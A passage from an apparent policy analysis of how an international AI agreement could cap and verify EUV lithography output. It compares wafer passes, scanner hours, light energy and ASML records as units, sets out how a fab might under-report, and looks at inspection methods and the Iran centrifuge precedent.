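Quotas for memory and processors don't lower the maximum if they match the proportions AI needs. Lopsided quotas cut it roughly in half, but they do so by making either memory or processors scarce for everyone.

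The memory quota would also be easier to avoid than the logic quota. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that Micron was making the world's densest DRAM without EUV, while Samsung had suffered from adopting it too early. DRAM makers have since taken up more EUV, but a cap would give them a reason to reduce their use of it. If they moved half of their EUV passes to immersion, the limit in the third row would rise from 45 to about 91 gigawatts. A tight logic quota would be more difficult to avoid, because the finest logic layers are harder to print without EUV.

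Inspectors would need little more than a count of passes at each site to check these quotas, since companies such as TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron specialise in logic or in memory. Samsung makes both, so inspectors would need to account for its logic and memory lines separately and watch for scanners or wafers moving between them.

### A budget for AI chips alone

A budget of 40 million passes for AI chips would hold them at about 20 gigawatts without limiting chips for phones and PCs. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know what each pass was printing. Each mask carries one layer of a particular product or group of products, so inspectors could count a scanner's passes by product from its record of the masks it used, as long as they knew what was on every mask. But chipmakers and their customers guard those designs closely, and an inspector who could read them could also leak them to a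 competitor.

The treaty would then have to say which products are AI chips. Patel expects most of the chips in Nvidia's Rubin family to be on 3 nm by the end of the year, including network chips and a general-purpose processor. Amazon makes both an AI chip, Trainium, and an ordinary server processor, Graviton, on the same process. If the budget covered only the main AI processors, every other chip in an AI data centre would be exempt, and the 40 million passes would be enough for many more AI processors. If the budget covered every chip in an AI data centre, inspectors at the scanner could no longer tell which passes to count, since an ordinary memory chip or server processor may or may not end up in one. They would have to follow chips from the fab to the buyer, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement proposes.

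Even this budget wouldn't stop chipmakers from using fewer passes per wafer. If the 3 nm wafers in Patel's estimate took 16 EUV passes instead of 20, a gigawatt would need about 1.78 million passes instead of 2 million, and 40 million passes would be enough for 22 gigawatts. If inspectors could already identify every AI wafer, they would do better to cap the number of those wafers, or of the chips on them.

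## Would exposure hours be a better unit than wafer passes?

To enforce a cap on wafer passes, inspectors need a count of exposures from inside the fab, which chipmakers may refuse to share. Chipmakers might more readily accept a limit on how long their scanners run. For the reference fleet, the limit would be 100 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 8,760, or about 670,000 hours a year, which the owner could divide freely among its scanners.

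### Three kinds of hours

A treaty would have to define which hours count, because a scanner can be on without processing wafers, and it is not always exposing a wafer while it processes one.

| Definition | Machine record | Reference fleet, hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on and fit to run | Log of the scanner's E10 states | 788,000 |
| Processing wafers | The tool's activity record under SEMI's E116 standard | 670,000 |
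| Light falling on a wafer | The source controller's record of its bursts | 490,000 |

A cap on available hours, the hours that scanners are switched on, would achieve little more than a cap on scanners. A scanner uses up its allowance as fast when waiting for wafers as when exposing them, so the owner could fill the idle hours without using any more of the allowance. The three changes applied earlier to the reference fleet would still raise its output by 79%.

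Processing hours are the same as the "exposure hours" in the earlier calculations. According to SEMI, E116 is a companion to E10 that details what a tool or module is doing, task by task. Fab software can translate this record into E10 states. In Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, a tool reported as busy counts as productive and an idle one as standby. A scanner running an engineer's experiment is also busy, so inspectors would do best to count every busy hour and set the ceiling on the same basis.

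The light is on for only part of that time. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes a source that fires a burst of pulses for each field and pauses while the scanner moves to the next. The light is typically on 60% of the time. The simple timing model gives 55% for the standard test wafer and 73% for the reference fleet's wafers, which need a higher dose. A cap on light-on time would work least well if sources became brighter. Doubling the power halves the time each wafer spends under the light, so 490,000 hours would allow twice as many passes.

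### Capping the hours of processing

Processing hours are the most sensible of the three, but they still don't account for speed. The table shows how many million passes a year the reference fleet could perform after each change under three caps.

| Change | Cap on rated throughput | Cap on processing hours | Cap on hours × rated throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220-wafer machines | 64.3 | 88.5 | 64.3 |
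| Utilization of 0.95 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Achieved fraction of 0.70 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| All three | 83.9 | 103.2 | 75.1 |

The hours cap limits how long the scanners run but not how fast they are, the reverse of the cap on rated throughput. It therefore blocks the gain from busier scanners but allows the larger gain from faster ones. With all three changes, output rises by 60% under the hours cap, compared with 30% under the throughput cap.

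The gap would widen over time. The reference fleet already runs for 77% of the hours in a year, so running without a break would add only 31% more hours. Throughput has much more room to grow. Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* reports a projection that it will eventually reach 400–500 wafers per hour. At 400, with nothing else changed, the same 670,000 hours would produce 161 million passes, two and a half times today's figure.

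The owner could buy faster scanners, give them all the permitted hours and leave the old ones idle instead of scrapping them. As under a cap on passes, the idle machines would be a reserve if the country left the agreement.

A fab can also get more from each processing hour without buying anything. According to *Hidden equipment productivity opportunities in semiconductor fabrication operations*, a peer-reviewed article, machines often lose time to delays while the monitoring system lists them as busy. In a pilot at an Intel fab making 45 nm chips, a custom-built system cut the average delay by 37%. That process predates EUV production, but EUV scanners could lose time in the same way. If such delays took up 5 of the 37.5 seconds each wafer needs in the reference fleet, cutting them by 37% would raise output by about 5% with no change in recorded hours.

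### Weighting the hours by speed

A cap on each scanner's hours multiplied by its rated throughput blocks the gains from both faster and busier machines. The reference fleet's ceiling would be 670,000 hours × 160 wafers an hour, or about 107 million rated wafers a year. The fleet actually exposes 60% of that number. A 220-wafer machine would use up the ceiling 37.5% faster than a 160-wafer machine, so switching to it would bring no gain.

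Weighting exposure hours by each scanner's rated throughput is close to counting wafer passes, since it omits only the fraction of that throughput the scanner achieves. But it would still miss changes in dose, as a cap on rated throughput does. Without changing the weighted total, switching resists as in the earlier example would add nearly 50% to output, and doubling the source power would add about 30%. Inspectors would also face every dispute about ratings.

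### Capping the light itself

Another option is to cap the energy of the light that reaches the wafers. The amount per wafer follows from the conditions under which ASML specifies throughput, which Maas and colleagues give as 96 full fields at 30 mJ/cm²:

8.58 cm² per field × 96 fields × 30 mJ/cm² ≈ 25 J per wafer

The wafer itself receives about 21 J. The 96 fields total 824 cm², but a 300 mm wafer has an area of only 707 cm², so some of the light falls past its edge.

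The power requirement in Fomenkov and colleagues' review provides a rough check. They calculated that a scanner exposing 100 wafers per hour, with the light on 60% of the time, needs more than about 0.55 W at the wafer. That comes to at least 12 J per wafer. At 20 mJ/cm², the dose they seem to have assumed, the calculation above gives 16.5 J, which is the same order of magnitude.

The reference fleet uses a dose of 50 mJ/cm², or about 41 J per wafer if its narrower fields cover the same total area. Its 64.3 million passes a year therefore take about 2.65 billion joules, which is only about 740 kilowatt-hours for all 100 scanners.

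Under a cap at that level, the owner would gain nothing by installing stronger sources or running longer, because either would only use up the energy sooner. The owner could still gain by using less light per wafer. Cutting the dose from 50 to 40 mJ/cm² would allow 80.4 million passes, 25% more. The same cut adds only 17% under a cap on hours, because a lower dose does not shorten the time spent loading and aligning wafers.

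Resist makers and research institutes are already working on lower doses. Van Gerven (2026), in *Imec boosts metal-oxide resist performance*, reports that imec made a resist respond 15–20% faster by adding oxygen while baking the wafer after exposure. If the dose falls to match, an energy cap would allow 15–20% more passes and, in the timing model, a cap on hours would allow 11–14% more. The scanner would not need modifying, so inspectors who watched only its hardware would miss the change.

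Random printing faults limit how far the dose can fall. At a lower dose, fewer photons reach each feature, and chance variation in their number can break a line or join it to its neighbour. In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), Allen Gabor of IBM says such variation is increasingly the main limit on manufacturing as patterns get tighter. If a new process with finer features needed 70 mJ/cm² instead of 50, the reference fleet's energy would cover only 46 million passes. An unchanged energy cap would therefore allow fewer passes as chipmakers moved to finer processes, unless better resists offset the increase in dose.

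An energy cap would also favour the opposite choice from a cap on passes. Suppose a layer takes either one High-NA exposure at 60 mJ/cm² or two low-NA exposures at 20 mJ/cm² each. A cap on passes would favour the single exposure, but the pair uses a third less light, so an energy cap would favour the pair.

The treaty would have to specify where to measure the dose. For one durability test, ASML lists the same exposure as 50 mJ/cm² by sensor and 35 mJ/cm² in the resist. An owner that could switch from the first figure to the second after the ceiling was set could do 43% more exposure under the same ceiling.

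### Could pulse counters measure the light?

EUV sources produce light in pulses, and their makers already count them. Fomenkov and colleagues report collector mirrors that lasted more than 100 billion pulses, and a later conference abstract from SPIE, the optics society, describes progress towards a trillion. Sun reports in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)* that SEMI added new measures of use to its E10 standard in 2021, including pulse counts for the excimer lasers in exposure equipment. Excimer lasers power DUV scanners, but the same measure could be used for EUV sources.

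A pulse count is a poor measure of energy, however, because the light energy per pulse differs between sources. The table shows this energy for three sources, calculated by dividing each source's power by the number of laser pulses it fires each second.

| Source power | Tin droplets per second | Laser pulses per droplet | Light per laser pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W | 50,000 | 2 | 2.5 mJ |
| 600 W | 60,000 | 2 | 5.0 mJ |
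| 1,000 W (planned) | 100,000 | 3 | 3.3 mJ |

The droplet rates for the two stronger sources come from Bits&Chips, though heise online gives 50,000 a second for current machines. Under a cap on laser pulses, an owner could double its light by replacing a 250 W source with a 600 W one. Inspectors could use a different conversion factor for each model, but some pulses produce no light. *Method of timing laser beam pulses to regulate extreme ultraviolet light dosing* (Crouch, Jacques and colleagues, 2014), a patent now assigned to ASML, describes a laser that keeps firing but deliberately misses some droplets to hold the dose steady. In its example, a source that gives 35 W at 50,000 pulses a second is held at 30 W, even at 60,000 pulses a second. At the higher rate, about 29% of the pulses would have to miss.

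Counting only the droplets hit would solve that problem, but the collector also affects how much light each droplet contributes. Fomenkov and colleagues show that an NXE:3300 collector lost about 0.4% of its reflectivity per billion pulses, or roughly 20% after 50 billion. A pulse cap would give the owner a reason to replace collectors early, and the owner could also install more reflective ones. Maas and colleagues report that a more reflective collector helped an NXE:3600D reach 185 wafers per hour in a test at ASML, above its rating of 160.

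Most of the light is then lost on the way to the wafer. In Fomenkov and colleagues' example, 200 W leaves the source and 0.55 W, or about 0.3%, reaches the wafer. ASML does not disclose this share for its current machines, according to heise online. Inspectors would therefore have to measure energy at the wafer or calculate it from the dose and exposed area of each pass. Pulse counters could at most help them spot a scanner that had been used far more than its owner declared.

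### What a clock gives away

The best argument for hours is that they are a simple unit and reveal little. An annual total of processing hours does not show how many EUV layers a process has, what dose they need or which customer's chips the fab is printing. A detailed log of passes, with times and mask names, could show most of this.

An annual total of wafer passes would reveal little more than a total of exposure hours, so the advantage of hours lies mainly in how the figure is checked. Inspectors who doubted a pass total would want to see the log behind it, but they could check an hours total against a clock. Hours would still show how busy a fab is, which its customers could use when negotiating prices.

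The clock also needs a firm rule for when to start and stop. If it paused during the 10 seconds spent loading, aligning and moving each wafer, the reference fleet would record 27% fewer hours for the same work. The clock should run from the moment the first wafer of a batch enters the scanner until the last one leaves, including any delays.

Even a perfect clock would allow 60% growth in the reference fleet, which is a large drawback to accept for simplicity. Hours would be more useful as a loose check on declared passes. In the timing model, the basic scanner cannot expose more than 193 test wafers per hour at any dose, so 670,000 hours allow at most about 129 million passes. An owner that declared 64 million and performed 90 million would go undetected. To catch it, inspectors would also need to know the doses and field layouts, which a clock was supposed to keep private.

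## Which of these figures can be checked from outside the fab?

To check a declared number of passes, verifiers would need more evidence than a clock provides, and the evidence they could get would depend on who gave them access. ASML's sales figures are public, and its internal files contain far more information. Most traces of the passes themselves are inside the fab, where verifiers need the owner's permission to look.

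### Counting scanners from published figures

ASML publishes how many EUV scanners it sells each year, but these are not exactly the scanners it ships that year. The *Financial performance* chapter of its 2025 annual report lists 44 low-NA and four High-NA systems "recognized" in sales that year, up from 42 and two in 2024. A company recognizes a sale when accounting rules let it book the revenue, which can be months after the machine leaves the factory. Press reports have described the 44 low-NA systems as shipments.

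ASML's sales figures for High-NA scanners include fewer machines than TrendForce counts. ASML had recognized sales of six by the end of 2025 and expected to ship four or five more in 2026, for a total of at most 11. TrendForce reports that ten were already running at four customers in 2026 and that three more were being shipped and installed. At least two of these 13 are therefore missing from the sales figures. Some may have been waiting for a customer's acceptance, and ASML may never have sold the one in the laboratory it shares with imec.

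An outsider can still add up the low-NA fleet. Maas and colleagues counted 190 scanners shipped by the end of March 2023, and ASML recognized revenue on another 86 in 2024 and 2025. Judging by the pace of shipments in 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, a fair guess for the last nine months of 2023 is 27 to 40 machines. If nobody has retired any, the total at the end of 2025 was between 303 and 316, which is 10–15% above the middle of Patel's range of 250–300 for early 2026. An error of 15% on a cap of 300 machines is 45 scanners, about as many as ASML sold in 2025.

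Customs records and export licences could help governments find out where EUV scanners went. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using customs data to track AI hardware. They base this on Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check arms exports before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. They warn that a country could evade customs analysis by making its own chips. This is less of a worry with EUV scanners because only ASML sells them.

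Export licences and customs records leave gaps in a scanner count. A licence proves that a government allowed a delivery, but not that it took place. A scanner that goes from the Netherlands to Intel's fab in Leixlip, Ireland, doesn't cross a customs border, and one that moves between two fabs in Taiwan never leaves the country. Scanners also ship as crates of modules, so customs officers would need ASML's help to tell a new scanner from a load of spare parts.

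There are few sites to check. In 2023, Maas and colleagues listed existing and announced EUV sites on a slide with 19 entries, two of which cover several sites each.

### Guessing speed from revenue

Rated throughput is harder to add up, because an outsider knows the rating of each model but not how many of each are in use or which have been upgraded. Unit sales are a poor guide because capacity can grow without them. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), ASML expected to supply about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 with roughly the same number of systems.

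Scanner prices offer indirect evidence of throughput. Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* quotes Dassen on the "very strong correlation" between improvements in throughput and average selling price. In 2025, ASML's revenue from low-NA scanners rose by €2.6 billion, although it recognized revenue on only two more of them than the year before. The two extra machines account for about €0.4 billion of the increase. The remaining €2.2 billion comes to €50 million for each of the 44 scanners, which strongly suggests that the average machine was faster.

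Dividing system revenue by the number of scanners sold gives only a hint, because it understates what customers paid for the finished machines. According to ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025), the company completed many NXE:3800E field upgrades in the first half of that year, and it booked the revenue under service and upgrades, as Dassen acknowledged.

The link between a scanner's price and its speed is also about to weaken, because ASML wants to charge for sharper images and better alignment as well as throughput. In *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Dassen says that ASML has concluded talks on this pricing with its key customers and that the full effect will show from 2028. After that, a higher price per scanner may reflect only better terms for ASML.

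An outsider can learn something about how busy the machines are from ASML's service revenue. ASML's *2024 Financial performance section* attributes part of that year's growth to higher utilization at certain customers, and the company gave a similar reason in 2025. It named no customers and gave no percentages, and the category includes DUV machines, spare parts and upgrades. Dassen expects service revenue to grow by around 50% in 2026. An analyst can infer that the world's scanners are getting faster and probably busier, but not by how much or in which fabs.

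### ASML's running totals of exposed wafers

The best public evidence for wafer passes is a series of totals that ASML used to show at conferences. Maas and colleagues give the cumulative number of wafers exposed on EUV scanners as 4 million up to 2018, then 10, 26, 59 and 111 million at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022. Dividing each year's increase by the number of scanners gives the average output per scanner, but the fleet was growing so fast that the result depends heavily on whether the scanners are counted at the start or the end of the year.

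| Year | Wafers exposed | Scanners shipped by start and end of year | Wafers per scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 27 and 53 | 113,000–222,000 |
| 2020 | 16 million | 53 and 85 | 188,000–302,000 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 85 and 127 | 260,000–388,000 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 127 and 181 | 287,000–409,000 |

The range for 2022 extends about 18% either side of its midpoint. Rounding adds little, since the two totals are rounded to the nearest million and their difference can be off by at most a million, or 2%. The scanner count covers only the NXE:3400B, 3400C and 3600D, while the wafer total is labelled simply "EUV". If that total includes wafers from older models, the true averages are lower.

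Output also varies widely between machines, which an average doesn't show. The 51 scanners that each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022 together exposed at least 25.5 million, about half of the world's total, although they made up well under half of the fleet. A verifier who applied the average to a particular fab could be wrong by a factor of two even if everyone had reported honestly.

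The latest total for the whole fleet seems to be 124 million, for the first quarter of 2023. To estimate today's output, an outsider has to guess how much the average scanner has improved since then. A fleet of 250 to 316 scanners would perform 72–129 million passes a year at the 2022 rates, or 148–187 million at Patel's rate of 591,000 passes per scanner. The highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest, so negotiators who wanted to freeze output at its present level could not work out that level from public sources.

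Newer wafer totals for High-NA scanners combine different kinds of work. ASML says Intel alone has processed more than a million wafers on them, counting early tool certification and testing, research and development, and volume production. That is at least roughly three-quarters of the 1.35 million reported for all customers. The totals for the end of 2025 also differ, with ASML counting more than 400,000 and Malik giving 500,000.

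Even a current and accurate world total would catch only large frauds. If a company with a tenth of the world's scanners failed to declare a fifth of its passes, the declarations of all companies together would fall 2% short of ASML's total. On the 2022 figures, that is about a million wafers, no more than the possible rounding error.

### What ASML knows

ASML could answer most questions about scanner count and rated throughput from its own records. It installs each machine and tests it with the customer, so it knows the model, the site and the initial speed. It also sells the upgrades. If governments required ASML to report every delivery, upgrade and software release, inspectors would have a list of scanners and their configurations without entering a fab. If an owner later moved a machine, the list would not show the move until the machine needed a part.

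ASML also has some records of how much its scanners are used. Maas and colleagues could hardly have identified record days and the 51 busy scanners of 2022 without wafer counts for individual machines. It is unclear from the slides whether the machines sent these counts automatically or customers supplied them, and whether every customer took part.

ASML's engineers learn a good deal on site. ASML says its customer support runs around the clock, and that engineers write "pass-down" reports covering 12 hours at a time. These reports should record when a scanner was down and what was done to it, which would help inspectors check availability. According to the 2025 annual report, support engineers also use AI to diagnose machines, which requires data on how the machines have been running.

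Spare parts are a cruder measure of use. At Hosler's figure of six collector mirrors per scanner per year, the reference fleet would use 600 a year. If its owner declared only 80% of its passes, inspectors would expect about 480 and might ask about the other 120. The owner could answer that its collectors wear out faster than average, which might be true. A large discrepancy in parts is therefore a reason to inspect, but isn't enough on its own to prove that the owner underreported its passes.

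A service contract priced by the wafer would be much better evidence. ASML would want a high count and the customer a low one, so a figure both had accepted on an invoice would be hard to dispute. ASML's financial commentary doesn't make clear whether it has such contracts for EUV. Service sales that rise with tool use could equally reflect a charge per wafer or the extra parts and repairs that busy machines need. Negotiators should ask ASML early on, because the answer would show whether a commercial count of passes already exists.

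How much data a chipmaker may withhold from ASML depends on the contract between them. ASML needs data on a scanner's source, stages and faults to keep it running. It has less need for the names of masks, the product on each wafer or the identity of the chipmaker's customers. A chipmaker could in principle cut the remote connection and rely on engineers in the building, who would see the machine mainly when something was wrong with it.

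That becomes more likely once ASML has to pass its data to inspectors, because a chipmaker that now shares wafer counts to get better maintenance would have a reason to stop. The treaty would therefore have to require ASML to report and chipmakers to keep sending what they send today. The inspectors would still depend on ASML, whose largest customers would be the companies under suspicion.

### A fab that hides a fifth of its passes

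A fab declaration is the chipmaker's formal statement of its tools, settings and output. Suppose an agreement limits the reference fleet to 51.4 million passes a year, but the owner continues to run 64.3 million and leaves 12.9 million, a fifth of the true number, out of the declaration. How difficult this is depends on what else the owner has to change to make the rest of the evidence consistent with the false figure.

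The owner could leave whole wafers out of its declaration. If each wafer needs 19 EUV passes, as in TSMC's N3E process, the fleet finishes 3.38 million wafers a year and the owner declares 2.71 million. The owner then has to explain away everything it bought to make the other 677,000 wafers and all the chips it sold from them.

It could also hide layers by declaring all 3.38 million wafers but claiming that each needs about 15 EUV passes instead of 19, and that older lithography prints the other four layers. Its purchases of blank wafers and sales of chips would then look normal.

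Either way, the scanners ran for longer than the declared passes require. At the fleet's real speed of 96 wafers per hour, 51.4 million passes take 536,000 hours, but the scanners ran for 670,000. The owner could falsify the hours, or report them truthfully and claim that its scanners are slower than they are. In the simple timing model, a dose of 67 mJ/cm² instead of 50 would slow them to about 77 wafers per hour, which would explain the whole difference. Inspectors could expose this lie by measuring the dose on a few production wafers.

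| Record | If the fab hides wafers | If the fab hides layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner's log of exposures | Must falsify | Must falsify |
| Log of processing hours | Must falsify, or overstate the dose | Must falsify, or overstate the dose |
| Factory software that tracks each wafer | Must delete 677,000 wafers a year | Must delete about four exposures per wafer |
| Purchases of EUV resist | Must conceal a fifth | Must conceal a fifth |
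| Purchases of blank wafers | Must conceal a fifth | No sign |
| Sales of chips | Must conceal a fifth | No sign |
| EUV masks | No sign | About four too many per product |
| Number of scanners | No sign | No sign |

The owner controls the first three records and can make them agree, but it doesn't control the sales records of its resist and wafer suppliers. Resist sales are the most useful to check, because the fab coats a wafer before every EUV pass, however it cheats. The amount used per coat varies, and a fab can stockpile resist, so comparing purchases with declared passes only works over many months. But an owner that bought a quarter more EUV resist than its declared passes needed would have to explain the excess.

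Checking masks works well for detecting hidden layers but is nearly useless for detecting hidden wafers, since the same masks print both declared and hidden wafers. An inspector who found 19 EUV masks for a chip that supposedly has 15 EUV layers could see the discrepancy without knowing the circuit. The inspector would still have to establish that the masks were for different layers, because the fab might keep duplicates.

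Electricity use is weaker evidence than it seems. The research firm TechInsights, in *EUV Lithography: A Power-Hungry Path to Innovation*, estimates that one EUV tool uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year and that all EUV tools together use about 11% of a fab's electricity. By these figures, 100 scanners would use about 1,020 gigawatt-hours a year at a site that used some 9,300. If a scanner's consumption rose in proportion to its passes, the hidden fifth of passes would account for about 204 gigawatt-hours, or 2.2% of the site's total. The actual share would be smaller, because a scanner also draws power while it waits, and a warm summer could change the electricity used for cooling by as much.

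Hidden wafers would be easier to detect from the fab's electricity use than hidden layers, because the wafers also have to go through all the etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Even then, much of the building's ventilation runs regardless of how many wafers the fab processes.

### Counters and surprise visits

Inspectors could avoid most of this inference by counting wafers directly. A wafer normally enters the scanner from the track, which coats it with resist, and returns there after exposure. A sealed sensor at the opening between the two machines could count each crossing and store only the time and a running total. It would not need any information about the mask, the dose or the product. The seal would be similar to those used on nuclear material, which carry a unique number and show whether someone has opened them.

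The sensor has to stay in place while engineers work around it in a room that must be kept nearly free of dust. It therefore belongs at the opening, away from the light source, whose parts need frequent replacement. If someone had to open the seal, inspectors could compare the time with ASML's service report. A second sensor on the track would make it riskier to block the first, because the two totals should match.

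The number of crossings won't exactly match the number of passes, because a wafer may come back unexposed after a fault, and a scanner could expose one coat of resist twice with different masks before releasing the wafer. The inspectors would have to accept a small discrepancy. With a tolerance of 1%, the owner of the reference fleet could hide 643,000 passes a year, as many as one of its 100 scanners performs. That is tolerable compared with the 12.9 million in the example.

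Without permanent counters, inspectors would depend on sampling, which looks fairly promising. Suppose the owner hid all the work done by 20 of its 100 scanners and reported the rest honestly. Inspectors who chose 13 scanners at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20. If all scanners under-reported by a fifth every day, inspectors could detect it by counting passes at one machine for a full day. They would count about 1,760 passes where the fab had declared 1,410.

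The owner could also keep false books only on some days. If it did so on a fifth of the days in the year, 18 visits on random days would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. (The New START nuclear treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year.) These probabilities hold only if the fab cannot switch to honest reporting when the inspectors arrive. A guard at the gate could give it half an hour's warning, which is plenty of time to change a setting.

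So inspectors should look for evidence that takes longer to remove, such as unfinished wafers, which spend months in a fab. If the 677,000 hidden wafers a year each took three months to finish, about 169,000 of them would be on the premises at any moment, filling nearly 6,800 carriers at 25 wafers each. An owner could not move them out in half an hour, and inspectors could count all the carriers and compare the total with the factory software's list. This test fails if the fab is hiding layers rather than wafers. To detect hidden layers, inspectors would have to look at masks or watch some wafers go through the scanner.

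Employees are another source. A false declaration on this scale needs the cooperation of people who run the scanners, the software and the purchasing department, and ASML's engineers also visit the fab. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties. They note that a determined government might stop its workers from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular in-person interviews. Interviews are probably most useful in fabs where a single purchasing worker could mention the extra resist.

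### Protecting trade secrets

Chipmakers would object that inspectors could learn too much. A competitor who knew how many wafers a fab sold could use even just the annual total of passes to work out the average number of EUV layers per wafer, by dividing passes by wafers. A full log would reveal far more, including how often the fab has to redo its work. If the agreement gave China and the United States seats on the same inspection body, each would worry about what the other's inspectors learned.

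Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to check compliance but not to see the details of the work. This is quite feasible for a pass count. The fab could keep its detailed logs and camera recordings on site and give inspectors a daily cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code calculated from the files. Any later change to the files would produce a different code, so the fab could not alter a day's records undetected after learning that inspectors wanted to see them.

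The inspectors would then open a few records at random. The reference fleet produces 36,500 scanner-days of records a year. If the owner had falsified a fifth of these, opening 14 would catch at least one false record with a probability of 96% and leave 99.96% of the records closed. The fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the log since that day, so inspectors would still need the recording or a counter to tell whether the log was true when it was written.

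Inspectors from a country without a leading-edge chip industry could read the few records that chipmakers did open and report only whether the figures matched. Chipmakers might accept this more readily than a visit by inspectors from a competitor's country, but it would still be much more intrusive than counting scanners.

### What the verification papers propose for fabs

Papers on verifying AI agreements discuss fabs mostly as the source of AI chips. They offer several ways to monitor a fab but little on measuring how much it prints. Wasil and colleagues come closest, proposing that inspectors use a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on the chips it could make, and examine samples of chips partway through production. They foresee that a manufacturer might evade these checks by concealing capacity.

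The number of machines sets only a very loose limit on the reference fleet's passes. One hundred scanners running at 160 wafers per hour for every hour of the year would perform 140 million passes, 2.2 times the real figure. An owner that declared 51.4 million passes but performed 64.3 million would still be far below that limit. The method therefore cannot confirm an ordinary declaration, but it could detect a fab that sold more chips than its declared scanners could print, which would suggest an undeclared scanner.

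Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add continuous monitoring of fabs, with inspectors, cameras, interviews, inventory audits and records of who has held each chip. They assume that the cheat is a government with ample resources. Most of their mechanisms need years of research first, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for better technology. Counting wafer passes is a good example, because it needs a far simpler device than a chip that reports what software it is running.

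Scher and colleagues also rely on access in their 2025 draft treaty. They think reasonable assurance about how a data centre uses its chips would require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, inspectors and mechanisms built into the chips. Cameras and inspectors could also monitor a scanner, where counting the wafers that go in is easier than determining what a computation was for.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips and, as a separate and simpler option, the complete shutdown of fabs, verified by satellite imagery and electricity monitoring. Electricity use is much better evidence of a shutdown than of compliance with a quota. A fab using several hundred megawatts has plainly not closed, but if a fab under a quota uses 2% more power than expected, the weather could be the cause.

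*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. (Barten also co-wrote the opinion piece that called for restrictions on ASML's customers.) It classifies two of the eight as including caps on chip production and three as including fab inspections, but none as including both. The two groups are less separate than this suggests, because Scher and colleagues do want fabs monitored, which the comparison lists under production tracking. Still, the proposals that would limit production contain the least about how to inspect it.

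Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today. They expect this to remain true for some years and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. If they are right, inspectors can concentrate on the few fabs they already know about, and the main danger is that one of these under-reports. They set aside commercial objections, so they do not address the trade secrets that make such a fab hard to inspect.

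An outsider could not get the missing information by counting finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million are 22% of the total, slightly more than the fifth that the fab in the example was hiding.

With counters in place, inspectors could know the number of passes about as well as the number of machines. What each unit demands is a different degree of access:

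| Unit | Public evidence | ASML's records | Fab declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner count | World total to within about 15%; ownership uncertain | Nearly exact, with model and site | Exact, by counting machines on the floor |
| Rated throughput | Rating of each model; numbers of each and upgrades largely guesswork | Configuration and upgrades of each scanner | Measured speed, from supervised tests |
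| Wafer passes | World estimates that differ by a factor of 2.6; no figure per fab | Counts for machines whose data customers share | Within about 1% with sealed counters; large frauds detectable by sampling |
| Exposure hours | Signs of rising or falling use | Downtime, and working hours if customers share them | Close to exact with a sealed clock |

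## What happened when other rules capped machines, capacity or output?

Nobody has capped EUV lithography, so evidence on how each unit works in practice must come from other fields. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both the machines that enrich uranium and the stock of enriched uranium. Fisheries regulators have tried close equivalents of all four EUV units, and American export rules for AI chips have set limits on a product with one dominant supplier.

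### Iran's centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas to concentrate the slightly lighter isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of this isotope, most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

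P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. A centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year is equivalent to a scanner's wafers per hour, and its rating can also be well above what it achieves. The Washington Institute gives a rating of around 2 SWU a year for the Pakistani model on which Iran based its first centrifuge, the IR-1. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, estimated from Iran's production that the IR-1 achieved 0.7 to 1 SWU a year. They thought its successor, the IR-2m, had about five times the capacity.

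A stock of low-enriched uranium matters because most of the work needed to enrich it to bomb grade has already been done. One bomb takes about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. By the formula, making this from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 SWU if the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Glaser and colleagues estimate that making it from uranium already enriched to 3.4% takes about 1,500 SWU.

Negotiators judged possible limits by their effect on "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1s and keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas. Before the agreement, Iran had 19,466 centrifuges installed, about 1,000 of them IR-2ms. If an IR-1 performs 0.9 SWU a year and an IR-2m five times as much, the formula gives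 these breakout times:

| Centrifuges | Ample stock of low-enriched uranium | Stock limited to 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 19,466, as installed before the agreement | about 1 month | about 2.5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | about 4 months | about 12 months |

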